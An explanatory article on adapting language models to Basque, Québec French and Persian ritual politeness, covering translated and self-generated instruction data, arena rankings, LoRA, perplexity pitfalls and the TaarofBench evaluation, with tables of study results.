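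They then fine-tuned it on one of two machine-translated collections. No Robots has 9,500 carefully written requests with answers, and SlimOrca has about 518,000 generated with GPT-4. Finally, they ran DPO on 61,135 translated preference pairs, for which GPT-4 had judged the original English answers. A native speaker marked each model's answers to 100 requests in Basque.

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
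|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's assistant, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 6 | 26 | 68 |
| Meta's assistant + translated preferences | 2 | 25 | 73 |
| Original base model + SlimOrca | 14 | 34 | 52 |
| Basque-trained base model + No Robots | 15 | 33 | 52 |
| Basque-trained base model + SlimOrca | 23 | 41 | 36 |
| Basque-trained base model + SlimOrca + translated preferences | 30 | 37 | 33 |

Translated instructions clearly helped, since the rise from 6 correct answers to 23 is too large to be luck. The smaller changes are less certain. Training on preference pairs added seven correct answers, as judged by one person, and Meta's assistant lost only four when trained on the same pairs. At the very least, the pairs did not help a model that knew little Basque. Even the best model fell far short of the 91 correct answers that Meta's assistant gave to the same requests in English.

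One preference pair shows how translation damaged the data. The English request is to classify the emotion in the sentence "I had a lovely day." The Basque request has *otoitz* ("prayer") instead of *esaldi* ("sentence"). The rejected answer also discusses a prayer, while the preferred answer happens to use the right word. But the preferred answer also explains *xarmangarri*, one translation of "lovely", when the Basque sentence uses a different one, *zoragarria*. DPO on this pair would favour both the correct word for "sentence" and an explanation of a word the Basque sentence doesn't contain.

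In the version published in 2025, Corral and colleagues note that they translated one sentence at a time, which can lose context between sentences and make the translations inconsistent or wrong. They also did not use any special handling for computer code or formulas.

### Instructions that a model wrote itself

Sainz and colleagues tested which components a Basque assistant needs. They started with three 8-billion-parameter models: the Llama 3.1 base model, the same model after training on Basque text, and Meta's assistant. They trained each on Basque text, English instructions, Basque instructions, or some combination of these, mixing the data for each model in a single training run. After removing duplicates, they had 18 models to compare, including Meta's unmodified assistant.

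The researchers avoided existing English instruction sets because a stronger model had written many of the answers, so any improvement could have come from that model's knowledge. Instead, they used a method called Magpie to have Meta's assistant write its own instructions.

An assistant model receives a conversation as one continuous text, with markers separating the user's turns from its own. The researchers gave the model only the opening of such a text, up to the marker that begins the user's turn. Since a language model continues whatever text it receives, it wrote a plausible user request and then an answer. A line at the top of the text steered some of the requests towards mathematics, arithmetic, code or translation.

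This produced 4 million English examples. The team removed duplicates, endless repetitions, unfinished requests and examples the model rated as poor. They trained on 1 million, because using all 4 million barely changed the test scores and seemed to make the answers worse in a small internal comparison.

The Basque-trained base model produced the Basque instructions by translating the English ones, with six hand-corrected conversations as a guide. It translated whole conversations and usually left code intact. In a small manual check, its translations were often much better than those of a conventional translation system, but some contained odd changes. For example, "Translate this sentence to English" became a request to translate the sentence into Basque.

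Nobody had to write a large set of instructions by hand, which makes the method attractive for other small languages. But the requests are those an American model predicts its users will make. One published example is a question about the difference between primary and secondary market research. Training on such requests can teach a model to answer in Basque, but it teaches the model little about what Basque speakers ask or how they like to be answered.

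### What each ingredient added

The table shows the results when the researchers started from Meta's assistant. The first column of results is the average over 14 Basque tests. The next two give scores on two of those tests, one with questions about Basque culture and the other with pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The arena score comes from people's votes, and higher is better.

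| Added training | Basque average | Basque culture | Grammar | Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 45.0 | 69.6 | 722 |
| Basque instructions | 56.8 | 43.0 | 83.7 | 918 |
| Basque and English instructions | 57.5 | 43.1 | 84.0 | 936 |
| Basque text | 62.7 | 66.3 | 92.7 | 942 |
| Basque text, English instructions | 64.2 | 65.2 | 91.4 | 1038 |
| Basque text, Basque instructions | 63.7 | 66.1 | 91.8 | 1050 |
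| Basque text, both kinds of instructions | 64.2 | 65.6 | 92.3 | 1050 |

Translated instructions alone raised the grammar score by 14 points but did not improve knowledge of Basque culture. This makes sense, because Llama wrote the originals and could not include facts it didn't have. Training on Basque text raised the culture score by 21 points. Basque text alone also raised the model's score on the same questions in English, from 50.5% to 63.2%. Local facts learned in Basque thus carried over to English, while the Estonian results suggested that reasoning learned in English can carry over to another language.

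Adding instructions to the Basque text hardly changed the test average, but it raised the arena score by about 100 points. Training an assistant on plain text weakens its abilities as an assistant, and the instructions seem to have limited this by acting as a form of replay. Meta's assistant scored 87.2% on school mathematics problems in English. Its score fell to 68.4% after training on Basque text alone, but only to 81.2% when the training data also included English instructions. People noticed the problem when they tried to hold a conversation with the model, but multiple-choice tests in Basque largely failed to detect it.

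Using English instead of Basque instructions made little difference as long as the model was also trained on Basque text. The 12-point gap between the two arena scores is within the margin of error. A model can therefore learn to answer requests in Basque without any examples of them in its training data.

Starting from Meta's assistant also worked better than starting from the base model. After training on Basque text and both kinds of instructions, the base model reached 61.2% and an arena score of 1025, while the assistant reached 64.2% and 1050. Meta's assistant training was worth keeping because it was much more elaborate than what the team could reproduce with a million synthetic examples. The Estonian team, which started from a base model, later recovered some of that training by adding the chat vector.

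The model trained on Basque text and English instructions improved in Basque but got worse in English and Spanish. On the four tests that exist in all three languages, its average rose from 57.8% to 65.6% in Basque, but fell from 82.5% to 77.8% in English and from 76.8% to 72.7% in Spanish. The loss in Spanish matters because most Basque speakers in Spain also use Spanish.

Sainz and colleagues also checked whether the models still refused dangerous requests, using 50 safe and unsafe prompts on subjects such as drugs and terrorism. The model trained from Meta's assistant gave unsafe answers to 24% of the dangerous requests in Basque, compared with 44% for one trained from the base model on the same data. Starting from an assistant evidently preserved some of its safety training. In English, however, the new training raised the assistant's rate from 4% to 16%. Meta's unadapted assistant had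 the lowest rate in Basque, 8%, mainly because it misunderstood the requests and produced harmless nonsense. The test is so small that one answer changes a score by 4 points.

The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama assistant on Basque text and English instructions. Its average on the 14 Basque tests rose from 67.6% to 76.5%. Its score on Basque culture rose from 53.5% to 77.7%, above GPT-4o's 74.8% but below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 80.5%. Before adaptation, it had scored lower on Basque culture than the adapted 8-billion-parameter models.

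### From votes to a ranking

A model can grade a chatbot's writing, but this is risky in a small language. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (Arabov and Khaybullina, 2026) found that in Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, scores from model judges did not reliably track native speakers' scores for correct language. Sainz and colleagues asked Basque speakers instead, and in 14 days about 1,680 people contributed 12,890 judgements on 21 chatbots.

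Each participant typed a request, read answers from two chatbots and chose separately which had better content and which had better Basque, with ties allowed on both. A single judgment would not have distinguished a correct answer in poor Basque from a fluent but wrong one. Participants whose two choices conflicted also chose which answer was better overall.

With 21 chatbots there are 210 possible pairs, and so an average of about 61 judgements for each. The team combined them with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It assigns each chatbot a strength θ, and the probability that people prefer chatbot i to chatbot j is

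P(i beats j) = e^θ_i / (e^θ_i + e^θ_j)

A program then finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. Only the differences between strengths matter, so the team set their average to zero and converted each one to a more readable score:

score = 400 · θ + 1000

Suppose A beats B in 75 votes out of 100, and B beats C in 60 out of 90. The odds are 3 to 1 and 2 to 1. Under this model the odds multiply, so A should beat C by 6 to 1, or in 86% of votes, even if nobody has compared them. The strengths are 0.96 for A, −0.14 for B and −0.83 for C, and the scores are 1385, 946 and 669. If people also compared A with C and the result didn't fit, the program would choose the strengths that best explained all the votes.

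The Estonian arena's formula for the chance of winning uses 10 where the formula that Sainz and colleagues give uses e. A 400-point lead means a 91% chance of winning under the Estonian formula but 73% under the other, so scores from the two arenas are not comparable.

### How the adapted models ranked

| Chatbot | Content | Language | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1183 | 1093 | 1188 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1150 | 1082 | 1153 |
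| Latxa, 70 billion parameters | 1127 | 1083 | 1141 |
| Best adapted model, 8 billion parameters | 1047 | 1038 | 1050 |
| Meta's assistant, 8 billion parameters | 766 | 783 | 722 |

The larger Latxa matched both commercial models on language but clearly trailed GPT-4o on content. Overall, its 90% confidence interval overlapped with Claude's but not with GPT-4o's, although the formula gives GPT-4o only about a 53% chance of winning a vote against Latxa. Both commercial models date from 2024 and have stronger successors.

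Claude scored higher than GPT-4o on every Basque test that could be run on both models, yet voters in the arena preferred GPT-4o. Across all the models, though, the average Basque test score predicted the arena ranking well, with a rank correlation above 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement). Tests written in Basque, such as language exams and trivia, were among the best predictors, while average scores in Spanish did not predict the ranking.

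The arena results do not show how much adaptation improved the larger Latxa, because the arena did not include the unadapted Llama of the same size. The smaller models can be compared directly, and the gain of more than 300 points from adaptation is far larger than the margin of error.

### Who voted

Anyone aged 14 or over who spoke Basque could take part in the evaluation. Most participants had a university degree and a high or native level of Basque. Such speakers are good at noticing a wrong word ending or an unnatural phrase, so their language scores deserve some weight. The same population judged all 21 chatbots, so the votes are a sound basis for choosing between training methods.

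The volunteers' votes are a weaker guide to how well Latxa would serve the public. Volunteers chose to take part and wrote their own requests, which therefore reflect the interests of educated people who care enough about Basque to spend time comparing chatbots. A learner might prefer simpler language, and someone at a benefits office would ask different questions. Participants also had no particular way to check an answer on a subject they didn't know. The prizes, which depended partly on activity, attracted people who voted quickly and carelessly. The team banned those it could identify.

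The method also only compares answers with each other. Participants were told to choose a tie when two answers were at the same level, "good or bad", so the scores don't show whether either answer was good enough to use. A public body that wants to apply a minimum standard would need to ask participants a different question.

Dialects are another gap in the arena's evidence, because every chatbot had hidden instructions to answer in formal standard Basque. *Physical Commonsense Reasoning for Lower-Resourced Languages and Dialects* (2026) tested the larger Latxa and the unadapted Llama of the same size on stories about everyday physical events. In standard Basque, Llama did better at the basic task of classifying the stories, scoring 84.8% to Latxa's 81.5%, but Latxa was slightly ahead on two stricter measures. In the Western dialect, Latxa was ahead on all three. Training on Basque text may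 therefore help dialect speakers more than a test in the standard language would suggest.

The arena produced a ranking and the first preference dataset in Basque, which contains real requests, the competing answers and people's choices. Sainz and colleagues released the dataset but did not train on it. It could replace translated pairs in DPO and would give a model some evidence of what Basque speakers like, which translated American preferences cannot provide.

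### Basque models in 2026

The 2025 method takes a lot of computing to repeat whenever a better assistant appears. It took about 1,900 hours of processor time for a model with 8 billion parameters and 16,000 hours for the larger Latxa. In *Merge and Conquer*, Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this repeated training by training a base model on Basque once and then merging it with an existing assistant.

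A simple weighted average of the two models' parameters raised the mean score of Meta's assistant on Basque tests from 49.3% to 58.4%, compared with 61.8% for the 2025 method. Merging did much less damage to Spanish, where the merged model scored 67.9% and the 2025 model 64.6%. But it did not improve instruction following in Basque, which stayed at 40%, while the 2025 model reached 46.8%.

Adding the two models' differences from the original base model, as the Estonian chat vector does, worked better in Basque. The merged model scored 61.5% on the tests and 50.7% on instructions, about as good as full training or better. The same technique failed in Galician, where instruction-following fell from 58.7% to 35.0%. Valero and colleagues conclude that no merging method is best everywhere and that developers have to test each combination of model and language.

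HiTZ has also applied its 2025 method to newer and smaller models. *Latxa-Qwen3.5-4B* reports that a model with about 4 billion parameters, also trained on Catalan and Galician, improved from 58.7% to 71.4% on 16 Basque tests. The model scored 61.6% on questions from official Basque language exams, well above the 52.8% of the 2025 model that had twice as many parameters and used English instructions. On Basque culture it scored 62.8%, slightly below the older model's 65.2%. A better starting model evidently helps more with some abilities than with local facts. HiTZ reports only automatic tests for this model, which do not show whether Basque speakers would prefer it.

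Researchers have since used synthetic data for speech as well as text. In *Developing a Speech Language Model for Basque*, Sudupe, Hernáez Rioja and colleagues (2026) built a spoken assistant on top of Latxa. To do this, they translated an English collection of voice conversations and generated the audio with a Basque speech synthesizer. The assistant scored 3.86 out of 5 for the content of its answers, and its speech had a word error rate of about 10%.

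Latxa is now a public service as well as a research project. EuroHPC JU's *Improving the linguistic proficiency of the public open LLM for Basque* describes a grant of supercomputer time to the company EJIE and university researchers, starting in February 2026. They plan to apply a training method that has worked at 8 billion parameters at 70 billion, and aim to match or surpass the Basque of current closed models.

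## Québec French: when more local text did not help

The Estonian and Basque teams started from models that were weak in those languages. By contrast, most large models already write good French, but they learned it mainly from text written in France. In Québec, *attache ta tuque avec de la broche* (literally "fasten your woolly hat with wire") means "brace yourself". Someone in Paris would say *attache ta ceinture* ("buckle your seatbelt") and might not understand the Québec version.

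### Two varieties under one score

Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues (2025), in *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap*, tested 111 models on 4,633 expressions from Québec and 4,938 from France. For each expression, the model had to pick the right definition out of ten, so random guessing would score about 10%. Seventy-three models did significantly better on the expressions from France. Only 10 did better on those from Québec, and almost all of those 10 models scored below 20%.

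Aya Expanse, an open model with 32 billion parameters, got 81.5% of the expressions from France right and 53.9% of those from Québec. The gap was much smaller for the best closed models of 2025. GPT-5.1 scored 98.3% on expressions from France and 90.1% on those from Québec, though its error rate was still nearly six times as high for Québec.

If fairness means that a model is comparably useful to different groups of people, a table with a single row for French can't show whether the model is fair to users in both Paris and Montréal. The score in that row combines the two groups, so it can rise even while the model becomes less useful in Montréal.

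Training a model further on French doesn't necessarily help Quebecers. Beauchemin and colleagues tested eight models specialized in French. Four did worse than guessing on at least one Québec test, and none was among the best. Several were trained on English text machine-translated into the French of France. Quebecers who want a model that handles Québec French well therefore mostly need a closed one.

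The two lists contain different expressions, so the Québec list may simply be harder, and Beauchemin and colleagues have no human scores to check this against. In *RegioZH*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report human scores for their test of 2,607 questions about local expressions in five Chinese-speaking regions. GPT-5.1 scored 81.0% on the questions from mainland China and 57.7% on those from Singapore, while people scored 85.6% and 79.5%. The Singapore questions were a little harder for people and far harder for the model. The average score across 11 models ranged from 60.9% for Taiwan to 31.5% for Singapore, a difference that would not be visible in a single score for Chinese.

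Regional varieties also differ from the standard in spelling and pronunciation, but these differences seem to be an easier problem. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) rewrote standard questions in regional forms without changing their meaning. The average score of ten models fell by only 2.82%. It fell by 6.17% for the worst-affected group of dialects and rose slightly for another.

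Developers can improve a model's handling of unfamiliar spelling without any regional text. In *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, Srivastava and Chiang (2026) trained Llama 2 on standard German with random typing errors. Its score for recognizing what speakers of German dialects wanted rose from 61.1% to 71.2%, compared with 65.4% after training on clean text. But to learn that a Québec expression about a woolly hat means "brace yourself", a model needs text from Québec, or at least about Québec.

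### Nine models, 30 million tokens each

Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, tested how much local text helps. They adapted nine base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. These were five models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, three of Meta's Llama models, and CroissantLLM, a small model built for French and English.

Each model trained on 30 million tokens, less than a thousandth as many as the Estonian project used. These came from a collection of 86.7 million tokens. The formal part of the collection consists of out-of-copyright books, Wikipedia articles about Québec and news from the daily *Le Soleil*. The informal part is mostly web forum posts, with some social media comments and transcribed interviews.

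Every training run had the same budget, so the researchers could change the kind of text without changing the amount. They also paired Québec tests with standard French ones. One pair used expressions from Québec and France collected by Beauchemin and colleagues. In the other, models had to tell a correct sentence from one with a common mistake, using official Québec guidance in one test and a standard French equivalent in the other. Without the standard French tests, it would be hard to tell whether a model had learned something about Québec or just got better at French.

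The scores depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions. Beauchemin and colleagues had each model reply with the number of the right definition, and the Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion parameters got 9.8%, no better than guessing. Khan and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible answers, and the same model scored 35.9. A base model may have learned an expression and still fail to follow the instruction to reply with a number.

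### Training a small correction

Khan and colleagues did not change the models' original parameters. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small correction and adds it to the frozen model. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. If W is one of these, with d rows and k columns, LoRA replaces it with

W_new = W + γ · A · B

where A has d rows and r columns, B has r rows and k columns, and γ is a fixed number that sets the strength of the correction. The training program adjusts only A and B. Since B starts out filled with zeros, the model at first behaves exactly as before.

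Choosing a small r, called the rank, keeps A and B small. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, which Khan and colleagues used, A and B have 131,072 numbers each, together 1.6% of the original. This greatly reduces the memory needed for training, but it also restricts what the model can learn, because every row of the correction has to be a mixture of the same 32 rows of B.

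Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, measured the effect of this restriction by training Llama 2 on 20 billion tokens of code. The model solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems after full training, and 22.4% with the best LoRA setting, even at a rank of 256. But the model trained with LoRA kept more of its other abilities, averaging 61.7% on tests of common sense and science, compared with 54.5% after full training.

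Later work suggests that these differences depend heavily on the settings. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) finds that LoRA at a high enough rank matched full training on a one-billion-parameter model. According to *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026), full training can learn more and forget less than LoRA with a well-chosen learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters.

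Khan and colleagues used the same rank and low learning rate for every model, so that differences between models would not come from training settings. They acknowledge that these settings change the models only slightly and may underestimate what larger models could gain. If a strong model did not improve, the training may have been too light to teach it anything.

### Which models improved

The table gives each model's score on Québec expressions before training and the change after training on formal or informal text. The last column shows how informal text from Québec changed the score on expressions from France. The scores are macro-F1, which resembles a percentage of correct answers but gives each answer option equal weight. Guessing would score about 10.

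| Model and parameters | Québec, before | Québec, after formal text | Québec, after informal text | France, after informal text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM, 1.35 billion | 27.5 | +8.2 | +0.7 | +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 30.2 | +1.5 | −3.4 | +4.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 31.5 | +0.6 | −4.0 | +5.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 31.9 | +1.4 | −4.3 | +2.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 32.7 | +1.4 | −4.3 | +6.6 |
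| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 33.0 | +0.1 | −6.1 | +3.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 33.7 | +1.5 | −3.8 | +6.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 35.9 | −1.4 | −3.3 | +5.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 39.1 | −2.2 | −7.8 | +6.5 |

When the models were adapted with formal text, the weakest gained 8.2 points and the two strongest lost 1.4 and 2.2. The six in between gained at most 1.5 points, which is close to the uncertainty of a single score on a test of this length. The largest unadapted model scored 39.1, higher than every adapted model. For a public body in Québec, choosing a better model would have helped more than adapting a weak one.

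Khan and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on how well a model already knows the variety. The table fits that conclusion, but most of the evidence comes from CroissantLLM. It was also the only model built specifically for French and English, which could partly explain its large gain.

The same group (Khan, Saidani and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reached a different conclusion about model size in *Low-Resource Dialect Adaptation of Large Language Models*. After training three models on the whole collection, they concluded that adaptation was worthwhile only if the model was large enough. On Québec expressions, their 8-billion-parameter Llama improved from 5.8 to 8.9, while CroissantLLM fell from 2.9 to 1.8. But all of these scores are below chance, and a model would score 1.8 by always choosing the same position in the list, so the later study is a much better guide to what the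 models knew.

Training on informal posts by Quebecers lowered the Québec score in eight of the nine models and raised the France score in all nine. Both tests have the same format, so worse performance on multiple choice in general cannot explain the drop. It is not clear why these posts would improve a model's grasp of expressions from France. The practical danger is that a team training on them and checking only a standard French test would conclude that its work had succeeded.

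Grammar hardly changed. On the Québec grammar test, no model moved by more than 2 points in either direction with either kind of text.

### Why old books helped

To find out which text produced the gain, the researchers trained CroissantLLM repeatedly, leaving out a different kind of text each time and adding more of the rest to keep every run at 30 million tokens. With all the sources, the model scored 33.7 on Québec expressions, 6.2 points above its starting level. It scored 33.8 without Wikipedia, the largest source, and 34.9 without the forum and social media posts. Without the books it scored 28.3, losing nearly all of the gain.

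Another set of runs, which varied the balance of formal and informal text, suggests the same conclusion, though the amount of literary text also changed.

| Formal share of the text | Literary tokens | Score on Québec expressions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.8 million | 35.7 |
| 75% | 6.6 million | 33.9 |
| 50% | 4.4 million | 33.7 |
| 25% | 2.2 million | 32.2 |
| 0% | none | 28.2 |

The largest change comes from going from no literary text to a little. Without books, the model ends up at about 28 whether its text is all informal or a mixture of forums, news and Wikipedia.

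Training CroissantLLM on 60 million tokens instead of 30 million, half of them formal in both cases, raised its score by only 0.1 points, to 33.8. The larger run included 30 million tokens of formal text, as much as the formal-only run, which scored 35.7. Adding an equal amount of informal text seems to have cancelled some of the benefit of the formal text.

The books date from 1800 to 1960, and the test expressions come mainly from dictionaries of Québec expressions and proverbs. Khan and colleagues suspect that the books contain the traditional expressions in the test, but have not checked. Beauchemin and colleagues warn that their lists may include too many folksy or archaic expressions. The model may therefore have become better at older Québec French. A test based on text messages between people in Montréal could favour training on the forum posts instead.

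The result may be hard to apply elsewhere, because Québec has a large written literature that is free of copyright, and a variety that people mostly speak may have nothing similar. Khan and colleagues say that the effect of literary text needs testing in other dialects and languages. The safer lesson is that a team should find out which text helps before collecting more of it.

### Losses behind a steady average

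CroissantLLM's 8.2-point gain came with a loss elsewhere. The researchers also ran four general tests in standard French. Training on formal text changed the scores as follows:

| Standard French test | Before | After formal text |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: positive or negative | 50.4 | 56.6 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 35.5 | 41.0 |
| Reading comprehension: yes or no | 56.2 | 37.7 |
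| Sentiment of short texts | 25.4 | 25.5 |
| Mean | 41.9 | 40.2 |

The mean fell by less than 2 points, but reading comprehension fell by 18.5. Over the same training, the average of the two Québec tests rose by more than 4 points. Someone who saw only the averages would think the model had learned a fair amount about Québec and lost almost nothing.

The researchers then tried replay, replacing part of the Québec text with standard French. As the share of standard French rose from zero to half, the reading comprehension score recovered from 40.8 to 50.1, but the score on film reviews fell from 50.8 to 43.1. The mean of the four tests barely changed, from 39.0 to 38.6, so by that measure replay appeared to have no effect. The score on Québec expressions also stayed at about 34, even with half as much Québec text.

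The reading test has only 178 questions, so a single score could easily be off by 7 points. But a fall of 18.5 points is too large to be just noise, and reading comprehension fell with every mixture of text.

It is less certain that the model became worse at reading. The F1 score for one answer, such as "yes", is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the model's yes answers that are correct and R is the share of the questions whose answer is yes that it gets right. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no".

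In the versions of the tests that Khan, Saidani and colleagues describe, half of the correct answers are yes. A model that always answers yes therefore has 50% precision and 100% recall for "yes". Its F1 is 66.7 for "yes" and 0 for "no", which average to a macro-F1 of 33.3. Random guessing scores about 50. A model that answered yes 95% of the time, regardless of the passage, would score about 37, close to the adapted model's 37.7.

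The training may have given the model a strong bias toward one answer, which replay then weakened. Even when replay made up half of the training, the score of 50.1 was no better than guessing. A mixture of French and English replay worked as well as French alone, so a loss of French probably did not cause the low score. The researchers would need to publish how often the model answered yes to settle this.

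Other projects have also seen some scores rise while others fell. Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026), in *DiaLLM*, trained every parameter of three models on 20 million tokens of English from 18 regions. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters improved from 86.1% to 89.9% at recognizing sentiment in regional English but fell from 70.0% to 55.9% on a set of reasoning tasks. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds, in experiments with LoRA on a series of tasks, that average forgetting can stay low while performance on single tasks gets much worse. A team deciding whether to release a model should therefore look at the result of every test, not only the average.

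### A better perplexity with worse comprehension

Teams that have no test in their variety often use perplexity instead, which needs only ordinary text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token:

perplexity = e^L

If a model gives every correct next token a probability of 1/16, its loss is ln 16, or 2.77, and its perplexity is 16. This is the same uncertainty as choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and researchers measure it on text excluded from training.

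Trained on all the sources, CroissantLLM had a perplexity of 15.91 on Québec text. Removing the books lowered this to 10.46, the best figure in any of the runs. However, the version without the books scored 28.3 on Québec expressions, among the worst results of all the adapted versions.

Khan and colleagues explain that removing the books also simplified the text used to measure perplexity. In that case, the two figures come from different texts, so the model did not necessarily get better at predicting the same Québec French. Measuring both versions on one fixed sample would have been a fairer comparison. The mistake is easy to make because a team that removes difficult text from its collection will often remove it from its sample too.

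Perplexity is also lower for predictable text. In examples from *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a passage full of repetitions and one in very simple language have the lowest perplexities. Rare words raise perplexity, and regional expressions are rare, so a model could learn hundreds of them with little effect on the average over millions of tokens.

Perplexity has also been a poor guide to adapted models' task performance in two other languages. When Arabov and Khaybullina trained Mistral 7B on Bashkir, its perplexity got worse by 1.15 while its score on a text classification task rose by 4 points. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) reports that when a model was adapted to Basque, leaving English out of the training text made no difference to perplexity but badly damaged the model's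 ability to answer multiple-choice questions. Perplexity is still useful for noticing that a training run has gone wrong, but it can't replace testing models on the tasks speakers need.

### Understanding a variety and writing it

Khan and colleagues tested only whether models understand Québec French, and a model that understands a variety may never write it. In experiments by Painter and colleagues, models still used almost no features of regional English in their writing after continued pretraining. These features appeared only after supervised fine-tuning on answers that a program had rewritten with regional grammar.

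The judges, only two for each variety, noticed the difference in two of the three varieties. Leaving out ties, they rated the fine-tuned Llama more regional than an ordinary assistant in 84% of comparisons for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English, but only 48% for Australian English. The researchers also tried rewarding a model for every regional feature that a program detected. Of the three methods they compared at that stage, the one that optimized most strongly for this reward produced the writing that the judges found least regional.

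Some of the results read like parody. One model trained for Northern British English wrote that some advice had helped it make decisions "that align with me core values". Beauchemin and colleagues worry that a Québec chatbot trained on lists of old sayings could also sound like a caricature of a Quebecer.

Many speakers may not want a model to imitate the way they talk. A Quebecer asking about a tax form might be happy with an answer in standard French as long as the model understood the question. A model that uses regional expressions has to use them in suitable contexts. Beauchemin and colleagues give the example of *lâcher son fou*, which means to let loose and have fun. A model that always picks the right definition of the phrase can still use it in the wrong setting, such as a formal business meeting.

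## Persian: ritual politeness that general language training did not teach

At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver may say, "Be my guest this time." A visitor might thank him and get out, but an Iranian passenger would know that the driver still wants the fare and would insist on paying it. The driver's offer is an example of taarof, a system of ritual politeness in which people offer things they may not want to give, refuse things they would like to have, and play down compliments.

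A correct translation of the driver's words would not help the visitor tell whether the offer is sincere. A dictionary would not help either, although it can explain a Québec expression about a woolly hat. Sincerity depends on who is speaking, to whom and where, and Iranians learn to judge it from years of other people's reactions.

### A test with the expected behaviour written down

*We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) introduces TaarofBench, a test of taarof with 450 short role-play scenes in English. Each scene gives a place, roles for the model and the user, usually some background, and the user's opening line. The model replies in its role. A note hidden from the model describes how an Iranian would be expected to behave.

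In one scene, a boss pouring coffee offers an employee a cup, which the employee should at first decline. In another, an employee offers the CEO a traditional drink from the employee's own culture, and the CEO should accept because declining could seem disrespectful. About 70% of the scenes are taarof cases, in which an Iranian would hesitate, refuse or insist. The other 30% are direct cases, in which taarof would be out of place. Without the direct cases, a model could do well by refusing everything.

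The researchers took 30 types of taarof from 15 academic and cultural sources, including doctoral theses and an online guide to national customs. They wrote the original scenes by hand, and GPT-4 produced two variations of each, changing details such as the roles or the place but not the expected behaviour. The paper gives 100 originals in one passage and 150 in another, but only 150 fits the total of 450 scenes. Five native Persian speakers reviewed all the scenes.

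GPT-4 also judged the replies. It read the scene, the reply and the note on expected behaviour, then answered yes or no to whether the reply met the expectation. This is much easier than working out what an Iranian would do. The researchers graded 50 replies themselves and agreed with GPT-4 on 47 (94%). With so few replies, the true rate of agreement could be between about 84% and 98%.

### Polite replies that broke the norm

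Sadr and colleagues tested five models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and Dorna, a version of that Llama model trained further on Persian. They also gave 30 of the scenes to three groups of 11 people, including a group of heritage speakers, who know Persian from their family background. These are the percentages of replies that met the expectation.

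| Who replied | Taarof cases | Direct cases |
|---|---|---|
| The five models | 34–42 | 76–93 |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3 | 81.8 |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0 | 87.3 |
| Native speakers | 81.8 | 90.9 |

The models did about as well as people with no Iranian background. Both groups mostly accepted offers or answered directly when that was appropriate, but they mostly did the same when an Iranian would not. An average over all the scenes would partly hide this pattern, because the average depends on how many scenes call for a direct response.

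Polite Guard, an open classifier from Intel, rated 84.5% of Llama's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of the same replies fitted the Persian norm. For example, Llama's reply to a colleague's offer to share lunch was an eager acceptance and a question about what there was. That would be friendly in English, but in Iran it is too soon to accept. A company that screened its assistant with a general politeness filter would therefore miss most of these mistakes.

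All the models did best when the scene involved a gift. Sadr and colleagues suggest that this is because people in China, Japan and Arab countries also refuse gifts at first, so the models had probably seen the custom described in several languages. The hardest scenes involved making a request, where the models tended to ask outright, or receiving a compliment, where they tended to simply say thank you.

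### Training on Persian text

Dorna is a test of whether more training on Persian solves the problem. Its developer, Part AI, trained Meta's Llama 3 assistant further on Persian data. In Part AI's own evaluation, people preferred Dorna's answers in 36.9% of comparisons and Llama's in 17.4%, and the rest were ties. The training evidently improved Dorna's answers in general, but Dorna scored 40.7% on the taarof cases, a point below the Llama model it came from.

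That comparison used English scenes, which may have put Dorna at a disadvantage. When Sadr and colleagues translated the scenes into Persian, Llama's score rose by 12.8 points and Dorna's by 11.0. Dorna still scored slightly lower, at about 52% against Llama's 54%, so Part AI's training had added little knowledge of taarof.

Prompting in Persian helped the larger models far more. GPT-4o gained 33.1 points, DeepSeek V3 32.0 (reaching 68.6%), and Claude 25.2. These models had apparently learned a good deal about taarof but did not use it in English conversations, even though the English scenes were explicitly set in Iran. Removing the mention of Iran made little difference to the three larger models, while Llama lost 11.7 points and Dorna 4.5. Someone who wants GPT-4o to follow Iranian manners would thus do better to write in Persian than to mention the country, though this doesn't help people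 who can't write Persian, such as the visitor in the taxi.

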